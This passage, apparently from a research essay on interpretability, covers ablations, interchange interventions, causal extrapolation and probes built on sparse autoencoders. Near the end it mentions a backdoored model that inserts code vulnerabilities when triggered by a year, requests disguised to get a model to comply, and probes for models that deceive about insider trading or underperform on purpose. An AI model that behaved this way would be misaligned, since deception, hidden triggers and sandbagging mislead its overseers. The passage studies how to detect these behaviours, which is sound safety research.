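A good probe score makes the other three claims worth investigating, but the score would be just as high if the network did not use the property, as with phrase boundaries in BERT's output layer. Ablations, such as those on the truth probe, test whether the property affects the network's output.

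Even a clear effect from an ablation does not establish what role the ablated part plays, because an ablation can make a part look more or less important than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing a certain brain region disrupts the birds' singing at once, but permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit. This suggests that sudden silencing also disrupts other regions that the song depends on. Language models can show the opposite problem, because later components sometimes compensate for a removed attention head.

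Another of their examples concerns how parts are organised. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of a region in its frontal cortex show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay preceding the movement. Either half can apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Someone who only knew that both halves matter could not have predicted these results.

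### Patches that open an unused pathway

Effect and mediation can also come apart when the intervention uses real activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden units

h = (x, 0, x)

and returns 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second has a connection to the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal.

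Now we swap along the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. The formula turns the base activation (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced the third unit, and v has a perfect IIA score. The inputs differ in h₁, and because v mixes h₁ with h₂, the swap pushes that difference into h₂, which the network never otherwise uses.

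The direction v also meets Craver's 2007 conditions, if we count a direction as a part. Changing the input changes the activation along v, and changing the activation along v changes the output. But v fails the revised requirement that the part lie on a path from input to output, because h₁ receives the signal but has no effect on the output, and h₂ can affect the output but receives nothing from the input.

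Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found contributes little to the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that later components cannot read. For the residual stream, they had to approximate this by keeping only the part that three important later heads can read. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, and how often it switched the answer. A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the model came to prefer the other name.

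| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its unreadable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its unreadable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect after removing the component that cannot influence anything in a normal run, while the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such directions do not depend on anything the MLP has learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, through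 which all information at a position must pass, and checking more than the final output.

Wu and colleagues replied that these supposed illusions are facts about how networks arrange their representations. In one argument, they take the three-unit network and split the direction of its third unit, (0, 0, 1), into the part that the output can read and the part that it cannot. Swapping only the readable part gives an output of 1.8, whereas the full swap gives 5, so the one direction that everyone accepts appears to fail the test.

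This calculation leaves the readable part shorter than a unit vector, and they write that rescaling it would make the problem worse. But the swap formula requires a unit vector, and when we rescale the readable part to unit length, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because this network has a single output and so only one readable direction. The test therefore does not separate good directions from bad ones in the toy network, though it does give different results for them in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

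Wu and colleagues also regard the 4% rate of switched answers as a failure to find any structure in the MLP. They warn that log-odds can fall by about 50% when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. The warning is fair in general, but the effect here was larger. The model usually favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in log-odds would bring that to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a few components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

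The remaining dispute is about how to divide a network into parts. Makelov and colleagues concede that if we rotate the axes of the three-unit network, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and that an MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the position and normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely to be common, and point out that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, which seem to have different functions. This is a sensible reason to prefer their reading, though it rests on experience with other circuits rather than on the swap itself. Both sides accept that the swap changes the output, but that alone does not show that the MLP supplies the position in ordinary use.

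### Several explanations can pass the same test

Incompatible accounts can all pass every test of this kind. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a small network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs A and B is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. One is to compute "A or B" and "A and B" and return 1 if only the first is true. Another is to compute "A but not B" and "B but not A" and return 1 if either is true.

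The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively. The search found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 ways to assign logical operations to the units of each. A second search, for maps between the variables of two candidate algorithms and the network's activations, found 159 with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. By this standard, the network implements both algorithms, each in several places.

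The problem grew with network size. As hidden layer size increased from two to five units, the median number of valid interpretations of subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect maps rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect map.

These networks may exaggerate the problem, because XOR has only four possible inputs on which competing explanations could differ. Training a network on up to four logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations. But the problem remained in a larger network trained on realistic data to tell handwritten zeros from ones, where Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 subnetworks of the last few layers that reproduced those layers' behaviour. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help much, since several were often equally simple.

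One response is that an explanation needn't be unique if it supports prediction and control. Williams and colleagues similarly reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and say that different purposes call for different ones. That is right about descriptions at different levels, such as a cell and its molecules. It helps less here, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared accounts of the same behaviour at the same level, and these disagree about what the network computes on the way to its answer. We can use either account if both make the same predictions about every case we care about. But if they differ on an untested input, passing the existing tests gives no reason to trust one over the other there.

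### Stricter standards

Two proposals from 2026 try to close these gaps. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to treat their choice of what to study (neurons, features or circuits) as a hypothesis that later evidence can overturn. They say that anyone who claims a component has a role should state what operation it performs and predict which intermediate quantities an intervention will change and which it will not. They also recommend looking for what stays the same across training runs and models. In some studies, for example, the algorithm was fairly stable while the components that carried it out changed. The proposal would narrow the choice between rival explanations, but it does not say how much evidence is enough.

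Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, sets the more specific requirement that every positive result have a control that resembles the real intervention as closely as possible but carries no information about the property in question. The test case was whether language models use the real cause of an answer when they explain it afterwards. Adding an expert's endorsement of a wrong option to the prompt made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

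In the most promising result, a direction in the activations almost perfectly tracked which option the expert had named (R² = 0.95). Intervening along it had a clearly larger effect than intervening along a random direction with matching geometry. Many studies would have stopped at that comparison. But when Eftekharizadeh fitted a new direction in the same way to scrambled labels, intervening along it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the expert had named.

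A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions had changed its activations by different amounts, which weakens the result. If an intervention does no better than its control, Eftekharizadeh considers the claim that the model uses the property "not established". The claim may still be true, because the model could use the property through another subspace, in a nonlinear form or in components that nobody tested.

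## Why mechanisms are expected to extrapolate

Researchers test mechanistic explanations on inputs they already have, but they want the explanations mainly for predicting behaviour on new inputs. The argument that an explanation will carry over to new inputs has three premises.

1. A regularity in behaviour may depend on a correlation that a new setting breaks.
2. A mechanism keeps working in the same way as long as its parts and their organisation stay the same.
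3. Someone who knows the mechanism can therefore tell which changes would alter the behaviour and which would not.

A barometer on a mountain, for example, reads low even in fine weather. A forecaster who knows only that low readings precede storms at sea level will expect a storm every day. Someone who knows that the barometer responds to the weight of the air above it can correct for the altitude.

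*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example from machine translation. Spanish requires a translator to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in a model's training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron causes the model to choose the masculine "el". The neuron might detect doctors or men. The two mechanisms give the same translations throughout the training data but different ones for a female doctor. A researcher could predict the translation for a female doctor by knowing which mechanism the model uses, but not from its translations of the training data alone.

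Even given the premises, someone must establish in each new setting that the parts and their organisation are the same and that the explanation omits nothing that matters there. If the old correlation still holds in the new setting, knowing the mechanism gives no advantage.

### Causal invariance

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, state a statistical version of the argument. Let Y be the quantity we want to predict and X_S the set of its direct causes. In every environment e, meaning every setting that supplies data, they assume that

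Y^e = g(X_S^e, ε^e)

The function g and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and ε is independent of X_S. The distribution of Y given its direct causes is therefore also the same in every environment, even if someone intervenes on those causes or on any other variable except Y.

A predictor that uses variables other than the direct causes can fail after an intervention. Suppose Z causes X and X causes Y, with X = Z + noise and Y = 2X + noise. In ordinary data, we can predict Y by doubling Z. If an experimenter then sets X at random, Z no longer helps predict Y, but Y = 2X + noise still holds. A predictor can also fail if it leaves out a direct cause. If Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, and X₁ and X₂ are always equal in ordinary data, a predictor trained only on X₁ will predict 2X₁. Once X₂ varies independently around zero, the best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁, half of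 what the predictor gives.

The result therefore requires a complete set of direct causes. It also requires that nobody intervenes on Y itself and, in its basic form, that no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. Peters and colleagues mainly used it in reverse, to find causes by searching for predictors whose relation to Y stays the same across environments. This works only if the environments differ, because with a single environment and jointly normal variables, any set of predictors can pass the test.

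Even when the assumptions hold, the causal predictor is only guaranteed to be best in the worst case. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), write this as

θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

where ℓ measures the error of the predictor f_θ, and Q ranges over all the distributions that interventions on the features could produce. The causal predictor has the smallest maximum error over all of these, but under a mild shift another predictor may do much better.

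Nastl and Hardt compared predictors that used only causes of the outcome with predictors that used every available feature, on 16 tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. To predict diabetes, for instance, they classed education and past smoking as causes, and hypertension and heart disease as effects. The predictors that used every feature were more accurate in all 16 tasks, both on familiar populations and on new ones. Nastl and Hardt concluded that data of this kind probably do not meet the theory's assumptions, not that the theory was wrong.

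Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked more closely at three datasets with the largest gaps. Many of the features classed as causes had relations to the target that changed a great deal between populations, while many of the other features had relations that hardly changed. This suggests that some of the classifications were wrong or that unmeasured variables interfered. Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation, which in its simplest form is

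y = x + s·r + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a non-causal one, and s = 1 in the training data. When s was still 1 in the test data, the predictor that used both features did better. When s changed to −1, the predictor that used only x did better.

If x, r and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, the mean squared error is 1 + s² for the predictor that uses only x and 1 + (1 − s)² for the one that uses both. The x-only, causal predictor therefore has the lower error only when s is below ½, that is, when the relation between r and y has lost more than half its strength. Because x and r enter the equation in the same way, this result depends only on which relation is stable. Knowing that x is a cause gives us a reason to expect its relation to y to last, but the relation between r and y may last as well.

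This weakens the first step of the argument from probe benchmarks, that predictors drawn from interpretability should outperform other predictors under distribution shift. Even a correct causal predictor should do so only when the shift makes the correlations the other predictors use unreliable enough.

A trained network meets the assumptions of causal invariance better than data about people do. The activations that feed into its output are a complete set of direct causes, researchers can record all of them, and the weights fix the function g. But predicting the output from all of these activations means running the rest of the network. A useful explanation has to be shorter, so it leaves out parts that made no difference on the inputs studied. Like the predictor that used X₁ without X₂, it omits some of the causes, and it will hold on new inputs only if the omitted parts still make no difference.

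### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists face a similar problem when they use results from animals to predict what a substance will do to people. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised it in the 1990s, and the philosopher Daniel Steel named it the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) gives a simple version. A study shows that X causes Y in population A by way of Z. To apply this result to population B, we need to know that B has the same mechanism. But if we know that X changes Z in B, and that Z changes Y there, we know that X causes Y in B and don't need the study of A.

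Steel replied that we need not know the whole mechanism in the target. In his method, comparative process tracing, researchers work out the mechanism in the animal and then compare it with the human one only at stages where important differences are likely. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice, so researchers needed to know which animal was the better guide to humans. Trott recounts in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that the first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not, so the rat was the better model.

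Researchers need to make fewer comparisons if every effect of the poison has to pass through one late stage, which Steel calls a bottleneck. If that stage responds to the poison in the same way in both species, differences at earlier stages do not matter.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, ask how researchers can know that nothing bypasses the bottleneck. Doctors once expected certain drugs to prevent sudden death after a heart attack by suppressing extra heartbeats. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those given either of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest within ten months, compared with 1.2% of those given a placebo. The drugs had set off another mechanism that nobody suspected. Checking that patients had fewer extra heartbeats would not have revealed it.

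Howick and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that Steel's own example is circular because the comparison relied on studies of human metabolism, which made the rats redundant. But they point out that one of the human studies used blood samples in a laboratory and did not measure any clinical outcome, so it could not have shown on its own that aflatoxin causes cancer in people. The rat studies supplied evidence for the later steps, from damaged DNA to tumours, though it remains open whether those steps work the same way in humans.

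Khosrowi's objection is more relevant to prediction. People had already been exposed to aflatoxin, so researchers could look for its traces. Suppose instead that free bed nets reduce malaria in one region, and we want to know whether they would also reduce it in another, where nobody has a net. People there might use the nets for fishing. No records from the region can settle this, because the stage of the mechanism where people install their nets or don't has never occurred there. We could still test other parts of the mechanism, such as the insecticide's effect on local mosquitoes, or ask residents what they would do with a net.

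Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, conclude that knowledge of mechanisms is more useful for showing that an extrapolation is unjustified than for showing that it is justified. One relevant difference is enough to cast doubt on an extrapolation. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on adults up to age 65 but later killed some elderly patients. Howick and colleagues write that doctors should have suspected a problem, since the liver breaks down the drug and frail elderly people have reduced liver function. But to justify an extrapolation, we would have to compare most of the stages of the mechanism that might differ and also rule out unknown mechanisms that hide the effect. For example, exercise makes soldiers on fixed rations lose weight, but people who choose their own meals may compensate by eating more.

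### How far Steel's reply applies to neural networks

Applying an explanation of one model to another closely resembles extrapolating from rats to humans. The comparison also holds for a single model before and after further training, because the training can change the causal relations on which a prediction depends. Steel calls interventions that do this "structure-altering."

Studying a network with fixed weights removes some of the difficulties of extrapolation, because the model and the target are the same network given different inputs, with identical parts and connections. Researchers can record every activation and repeat any experiment. Howick and colleagues object that biological mechanisms can behave irregularly, as when an anti-seizure drug causes seizures. A network, however, computes the same output probabilities from the same input, apart from small numerical differences. Its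 architecture also shows where the bottlenecks are, such as the residual stream.

The parts of a model that are active can change from one input to another. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a feature linked to refusal, found with a sparse autoencoder on chat-formatted text, did not carry over to web text, although the weights were the same in both cases. Even with complete knowledge of the weights, we therefore don't know which parts will be active on a new prompt.

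Comparing activations at a bottleneck leads back to a version of the circle. The last layer reflects every influence on the output, but examining it tells us little more than reading the output would. At an earlier layer, new inputs always produce somewhat different activations from familiar ones, so we would need to know which differences the later layers respond to. Steel's method also depends on knowing where to look. Toxicologists had good reason to examine metabolism, but interpretability researchers have much less experience of where a network's processing tends to differ between kinds of input.

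*Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) explains that Steel's result supports the conclusion that a substance promotes cancer in humans, provided that the mechanism is undisrupted in at least some of them. That may be enough for a regulator to restrict the substance, but predicting what a network will do on a particular prompt requires an exact account of how its parts combine.

Unlike in the region without bed nets, a researcher studying fixed weights can in principle find a connection before any input uses it, because the connection is already in the weights. But searching billions of weights for such connections is hard.

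### A gate that opens on new inputs

A small change to the earlier two-variable network shows why this matters. Its hidden state contained a and b, each +1 or −1, and its output was sign(a). We now add a third component, c, which is 0 on every familiar input and 1 on some new ones. The output becomes

sign(a + 2cb)

The component c acts as a gate that controls whether b affects the output. When c is 0, the output is sign(a), as before. When c is 1, the output is sign(a + 2b), which has the sign of b because 2b is always larger in size than a. For example, if a = +1 and b = −1, then a + 2b = −1 and the output is −1.

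The table shows how often three ways of predicting the output are right.

| Prediction | Familiar inputs, a = b on 95% | New inputs, a and b independent, gate closed | New inputs, a and b independent, gate open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The output follows a" | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| "The output follows b" | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| sign(a + 2cb) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The account "the output follows a" is correct on all familiar data and would pass every interchange intervention between familiar inputs. When the gate opens, this account is no better than guessing, while a predictor that reads b, which did not affect the output before, is always right. The explanation that includes the gate is correct in both cases. In Pérez-González and Iranzo's terms, the part of the mechanism that runs through a is still present, but another part masks it.

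Familiar inputs and their outputs can't reveal the gate, because networks with and without it behave identically on all of those inputs. A tester might find it if they happened to try an input with c = 1, and a researcher might find it by noticing the connection in the weights. A researcher could also set c to 1 on familiar inputs, but the output would change only on the 5% of them where a and b differ, so someone who looked only at the average effect might dismiss it as noise.

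That experiment can mislead because it forces the network into a state that no familiar input produces. In the three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues built, setting the value of an idle unit changed the output, but no input ever activated that unit in normal use. In the example above, by contrast, a real input can open the gate. To tell a hidden part of the mechanism from an artefact of the experiment, a researcher therefore also has to trace the path backwards and check whether any input can activate it.

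Real models can have gates too. Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to insert vulnerabilities into code or not, depending on the year in the prompt. Attention heads can also change role on new data without being trained to.

### The claim that survives

An explanation that correctly describes every part of a fixed network that can affect its behaviour on a stated class of inputs will predict its behaviour on those inputs. Evidence from familiar inputs and outputs alone cannot guarantee correct predictions for the whole class. The objections do not refute this claim, but it is nearly true by definition, and no benchmark is needed to establish it.

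Researchers can produce explanations of a model from familiar inputs, interventions and the weights. The claim worth testing is that these explanations capture enough of the relevant parts to predict the model's behavior better than a black-box predictor when a shift breaks old correlations or activates new parts. This could be false even if complete explanations would predict better, because an explanation that leaves out a relevant part, such as a gate, can do worse than a predictor based on a correlation.

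A more modest claim is that researchers can use a partial explanation to judge when to stop relying on it. Suppose a researcher knows only that the output follows the variable a while another variable, c, is 0, and that c is somehow connected to the output. When c becomes 1, the researcher can stop predicting that the output will follow a, even without knowing what c does. A black-box monitor might detect that a prompt is unusual, but it would provide less basis for judging whether the unusual part affects the output. Pérez-González and Iranzo expect such warnings to be reliable in biology and social science, because a warning would be wrong only if a second difference exactly cancelled the first. False alarms may be more common in language models, where later components sometimes compensate for a change.

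To test the claim about obtainable explanations, researchers would need to write down an explanation and the range of inputs it covers before they see the new data. They would then choose inputs on which the explanation and the best black-box predictor disagree. If the explanation is usually right on these inputs, that supports the claim. If it fails, it has either misdescribed the parts at work or left one out. Both count against the claim, the second because researchers hoped that looking inside the network would help them find such parts. Lee and colleagues ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, which requires stating the range in advance. Otherwise, a defender could blame every failure on an undiscovered gate.

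## Head-to-head tests and how the competitors differ

The best-known comparisons do not follow this design. In most of them, researchers trained several classifiers on labelled examples, changed the data in some way and compared the scores, without first writing down an explanation of the model. The conclusions we can draw from the results depend on what information each competitor had and what it had to predict.

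### Two ways to read one activation

A dense probe and a sparse autoencoder probe start from the same activation h. The dense probe computes w·h + b. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, the type that most of these tests used, latent j has the strength

z_j = e_j·h + d_j if this exceeds a threshold θ_j, and 0 otherwise

The encoder weights e_j, the constant d_j and the threshold come from the autoencoder's own training. A sparse probe then multiplies the strengths of a few latents by weights u_j, which it learns from the labels, and adds them up. As long as the same latents stay above their thresholds, the total equals

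(Σ u_j e_j)·h + constant

This is a linear probe on h whose weights must be a combination of a few encoder directions. Suppose two latents have encoder weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), no constants and thresholds of 1, and the sparse probe gives them weights of 1 and 2. For h = (3, 1), their strengths are 4 and 2, so the sparse probe gives 4 + 2 × 2 = 8, as does a dense probe on h with weights (3, −1). For h = (1, 2), the second latent falls below its threshold and contributes nothing, so the sparse probe gives 3, while the dense probe gives 1.

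The two probes therefore differ in feature access, which is whether a predictor can read a given property from the information it has, regardless of whether or how the network uses that property. The sparse probe has fewer directions to choose from, which helps if they include the right ones and leave out misleading ones.

### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues ran their 113 tasks on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks include predicting whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. The labels describe the text or its subject, not what the model does with the text.

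Five baseline methods used the raw activation at the last token: the dense linear probe, a linear probe on the activations' main directions of variation, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a set of decision trees and a small neural network. The sparse autoencoder probes used 16 or 128 latents from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task as a practitioner might, by picking the one with the highest AUROC on validation data. They then recorded that method's AUROC on the test data. With so many methods, reporting the best test score for each task would have partly rewarded luck. They followed this procedure with the baselines alone and again with the sparse autoencoder probes added, and called the comparison the "quiver of arrows".

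Adding another probe to the set a practitioner chooses from can lower the test score. Suppose a sparse autoencoder probe scores 0.92 on validation data and the dense probe scores 0.91, so the practitioner picks the sparse autoencoder probe. It then scores 0.89 on the test data, where the dense probe would have scored 0.90.

In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure selected a sparse autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues were not surprised, because restricting the probe matters less when data is plentiful. They had more hope for sparse autoencoder probes in four difficult regimes.

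| Regime | What they varied | Comparison | Average result for sparse autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows | No meaningful gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver of arrows | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | Dense probe against one sparse autoencoder probe | No meaningful gain |
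| Shifted data | Eight altered test sets | Dense probe against one sparse autoencoder probe | Worse than the dense probe |

They dropped the quiver in the last two regimes because the validation examples no longer resembled the test examples, so validation scores were a poor basis for choosing a method. The eight shifted sets had 300 examples each. Two were harder versions of grammar and logical inference tests, and the other six used the changes to language and historical figures described earlier.

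Kantamneni and colleagues first suspected that the probes had picked up latents only accidentally related to the task. For three tasks, they had one language model describe the top eight latents and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for the inference task. The preprint is inconsistent about whether this helped on the third task. Both gains were small compared with the probes' losses from the shift.

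The "living room" task suggests a better explanation. The latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on the original English prompts and 0.64 on the French ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not respond to the French at all. The description was accurate for the English data but omitted the latent's dependence on language. A reader who took it as complete would have made the wrong prediction for French.

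Some descriptions were wrong even on familiar data. A latent described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. Another reached 0.82 at telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing, but it mostly responded to punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space.

Discoveries like these can help researchers find faults in their data. One latent repeatedly classed sentences as ungrammatical when a standard dataset labelled them grammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote differed from the dataset's label for 25% of them. On those sentences, a classifier using only that latent matched the vote more often than the dense probe did. But the dense probe could also find mislabelled sentences, and running it on ordinary text revealed the problem with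 punctuation.

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a small advantage for sparse autoencoder probes. Its probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, instead of its activation at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this method on 60 tasks. Against last-token baselines, the share of tasks that sparse autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the baselines included a probe that used the whole text and learned which tokens to attend to. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from using more tokens.

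Kantamneni and colleagues write in the published abstract that they could not design combinations of methods that consistently benefited from sparse autoencoders, though they do not rule out benefits on other tasks. This is a fair conclusion from a test designed to measure how useful sparse autoencoders are to someone building a classifier.

### Harmful requests in new wordings

Smith and colleagues studied a single task in more detail. They read activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. After adding altered prompts, they had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 shifted examples. Some alterations disguised a harmful request, and others kept harmful wording but asked the model to do something innocuous with it. The shifted set used new alterations of both kinds. A request counted as harmful if the user intended harm, even when a disguise got the model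 to comply.

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. Sparse probes on one latent could not fit even the training data. Sparse probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but they did clearly worse than the dense probe on shifted data. Smith and colleagues wondered whether the autoencoders had been trained on too few conversations, so they trained them further on chat data, which closed about half of the gap.

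They also trained a dense probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ instead of the activation h. The reconstruction can lose information about harmful intent but cannot add any. Compared with the probe on h, this probe's AUROC was 0.002 lower on new examples of the original kind and 0.048 lower on shifted data (0.039 with the autoencoder that had further training). On shifted data, it ranked roughly one positive-negative pair in 20 wrongly, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe on h. This probe could use the whole reconstruction, so the drop cannot come from restricting it to a few latents. The autoencoder had discarded information that was useful mainly on the shifted data.

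Smith and colleagues offer several other possible reasons for the sparse probes' results. The autoencoder may not have learned the relevant concepts cleanly, or may lack latents for some of them. It may also represent spurious correlations as well as it represents the true signal, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not stop it from relying on those correlations.

The comparison also leaves out how sparse autoencoders helped the team find faults in the data. Besides the question marks described earlier, the latents revealed differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts ending in brackets. The team removed these differences before training any probe, so the dense probe also benefited from the autoencoder's use. Smith and colleagues expect they could have found the problems in other ways, but are not sure they would have. They also point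 out that because the faults are in the data, researchers could inspect a dataset with an autoencoder for one model before training a probe on another model.

### Studies with mixed or better results

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reports more favourable results for sparse autoencoders from OpenAI. The study used an autoencoder with 512,000 latents on a version of GPT-4o and took each latent's highest activation across the text. Given enough training data, probes on these values detected harassment and violence better than last-token probes on raw activations. Applying the same pooling to raw activations did not help, so pooling alone does not explain the gain. But the study did not test the learned pooling of raw activations that reduced the autoencoders' advantage in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

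Tillman and Mossing also tested prompted probing, which adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" before reading the activation at the last token. They trained on English text and tested on other languages, and also tested a shift between isolated prompts and conversations. Testing both shifts on two kinds of content gave four comparisons. Relative to their performance on familiar data, autoencoder probes transferred worse than ordinary last-token probes in two of the four. Prompted probes transferred at least as well as ordinary ones in all four.

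One of their tasks concerned the model's own behaviour. They asked GPT-4o factual questions five times each, kept those it always got right or always got wrong, and trained probes on activations to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. All the probing methods did substantially better than asking GPT-4o whether the answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". But the model had no chance to reason before answering, and the selection removed questions on which it was inconsistent.

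Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, added up each latent's strength over all tokens and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. They gave a linear classifier all of these yes-or-no values, not just a small selection. On tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and toxic language, it usually did better than a last-token probe or a classifier based on word frequencies. On toxic text in other languages, classifiers trained on English scored 15% to 20% lower than classifiers trained in the test language. The full set of latents gave the best results in favourable cases, but a small selection did better on average across languages.

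In a second experiment, Gallifant and colleagues used a classifier to predict whether the chat version of Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly. The classifier worked well when the prompt included the right background passage, and its score fell by about 20% when they removed or swapped the passage. Latents from Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, predicted the 9B model's success nearly as well as the 9B model's own latents, and sometimes better. Since the 2B model's activations do not record how the 9B model computes its answer, the classifier probably relied on something that affects both models, such as the difficulty of the question. A classifier can therefore predict a model's behaviour accurately from activations without using anything specific to how that model works.

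In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found that neither sparse autoencoder latents nor linear probes were consistently better on data unlike the training data. They trained probes on Gemma 2 to judge whether a passage contains the answer to a question. On new examples from the same dataset, the best single latents were right about 80% of the time and linear probes about 90%. They then tested both on other question sets, equations with missing values, and questions that require recognising a celebrity. Some latents matched the linear probe on one of the question sets, and the linear probe did badly on the celebrity questions. Using more latents improved accuracy on the original dataset but not on the others.

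They also found latents that worked well on the celebrity questions and equations, but different latents did best on the original data. A poor result under shift can therefore mean that the selection method missed a suitable latent, not that the autoencoder lacks one. However, they needed examples from the shifted data to find the right latent, and a practitioner may not have any.

### Deception of unfamiliar kinds

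The same difficulty arises with deception probes, even when no sparse autoencoder is involved. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using simple examples, such as responses given under instructions to be honest or deceptive. The probes distinguished honest from deceptive responses in more realistic settings, including one where the model concealed insider trading, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

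Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested this type of probe more broadly, with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and ten datasets. The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on a small validation set, raised it to 0.721. Picking the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, an upper limit that can't be relied on in use. On one dataset, where models misstate facts they know, the original probe scored 0.374, worse than chance.

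Probes trained directly on each of the ten datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of them. Deception was therefore decodable on those nine, but training on the original examples did not produce a probe direction that worked for new kinds of deception.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether verbal descriptions could help find better directions. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. They identified the 100 main directions along which the training activations varied. For each direction, a language model described the contrast between the examples at the two ends and rated how likely it was to carry over to other settings. Yoo and Skapars then trained a new probe on the 19 directions with the highest rating in two rounds of scoring.

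AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 for reports that concealed insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.662 for deliberate underperformance. When labelled examples from the new settings helped choose the directions, AUROC was 0.929 and 0.832, respectively. On a third test the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room to compare methods.

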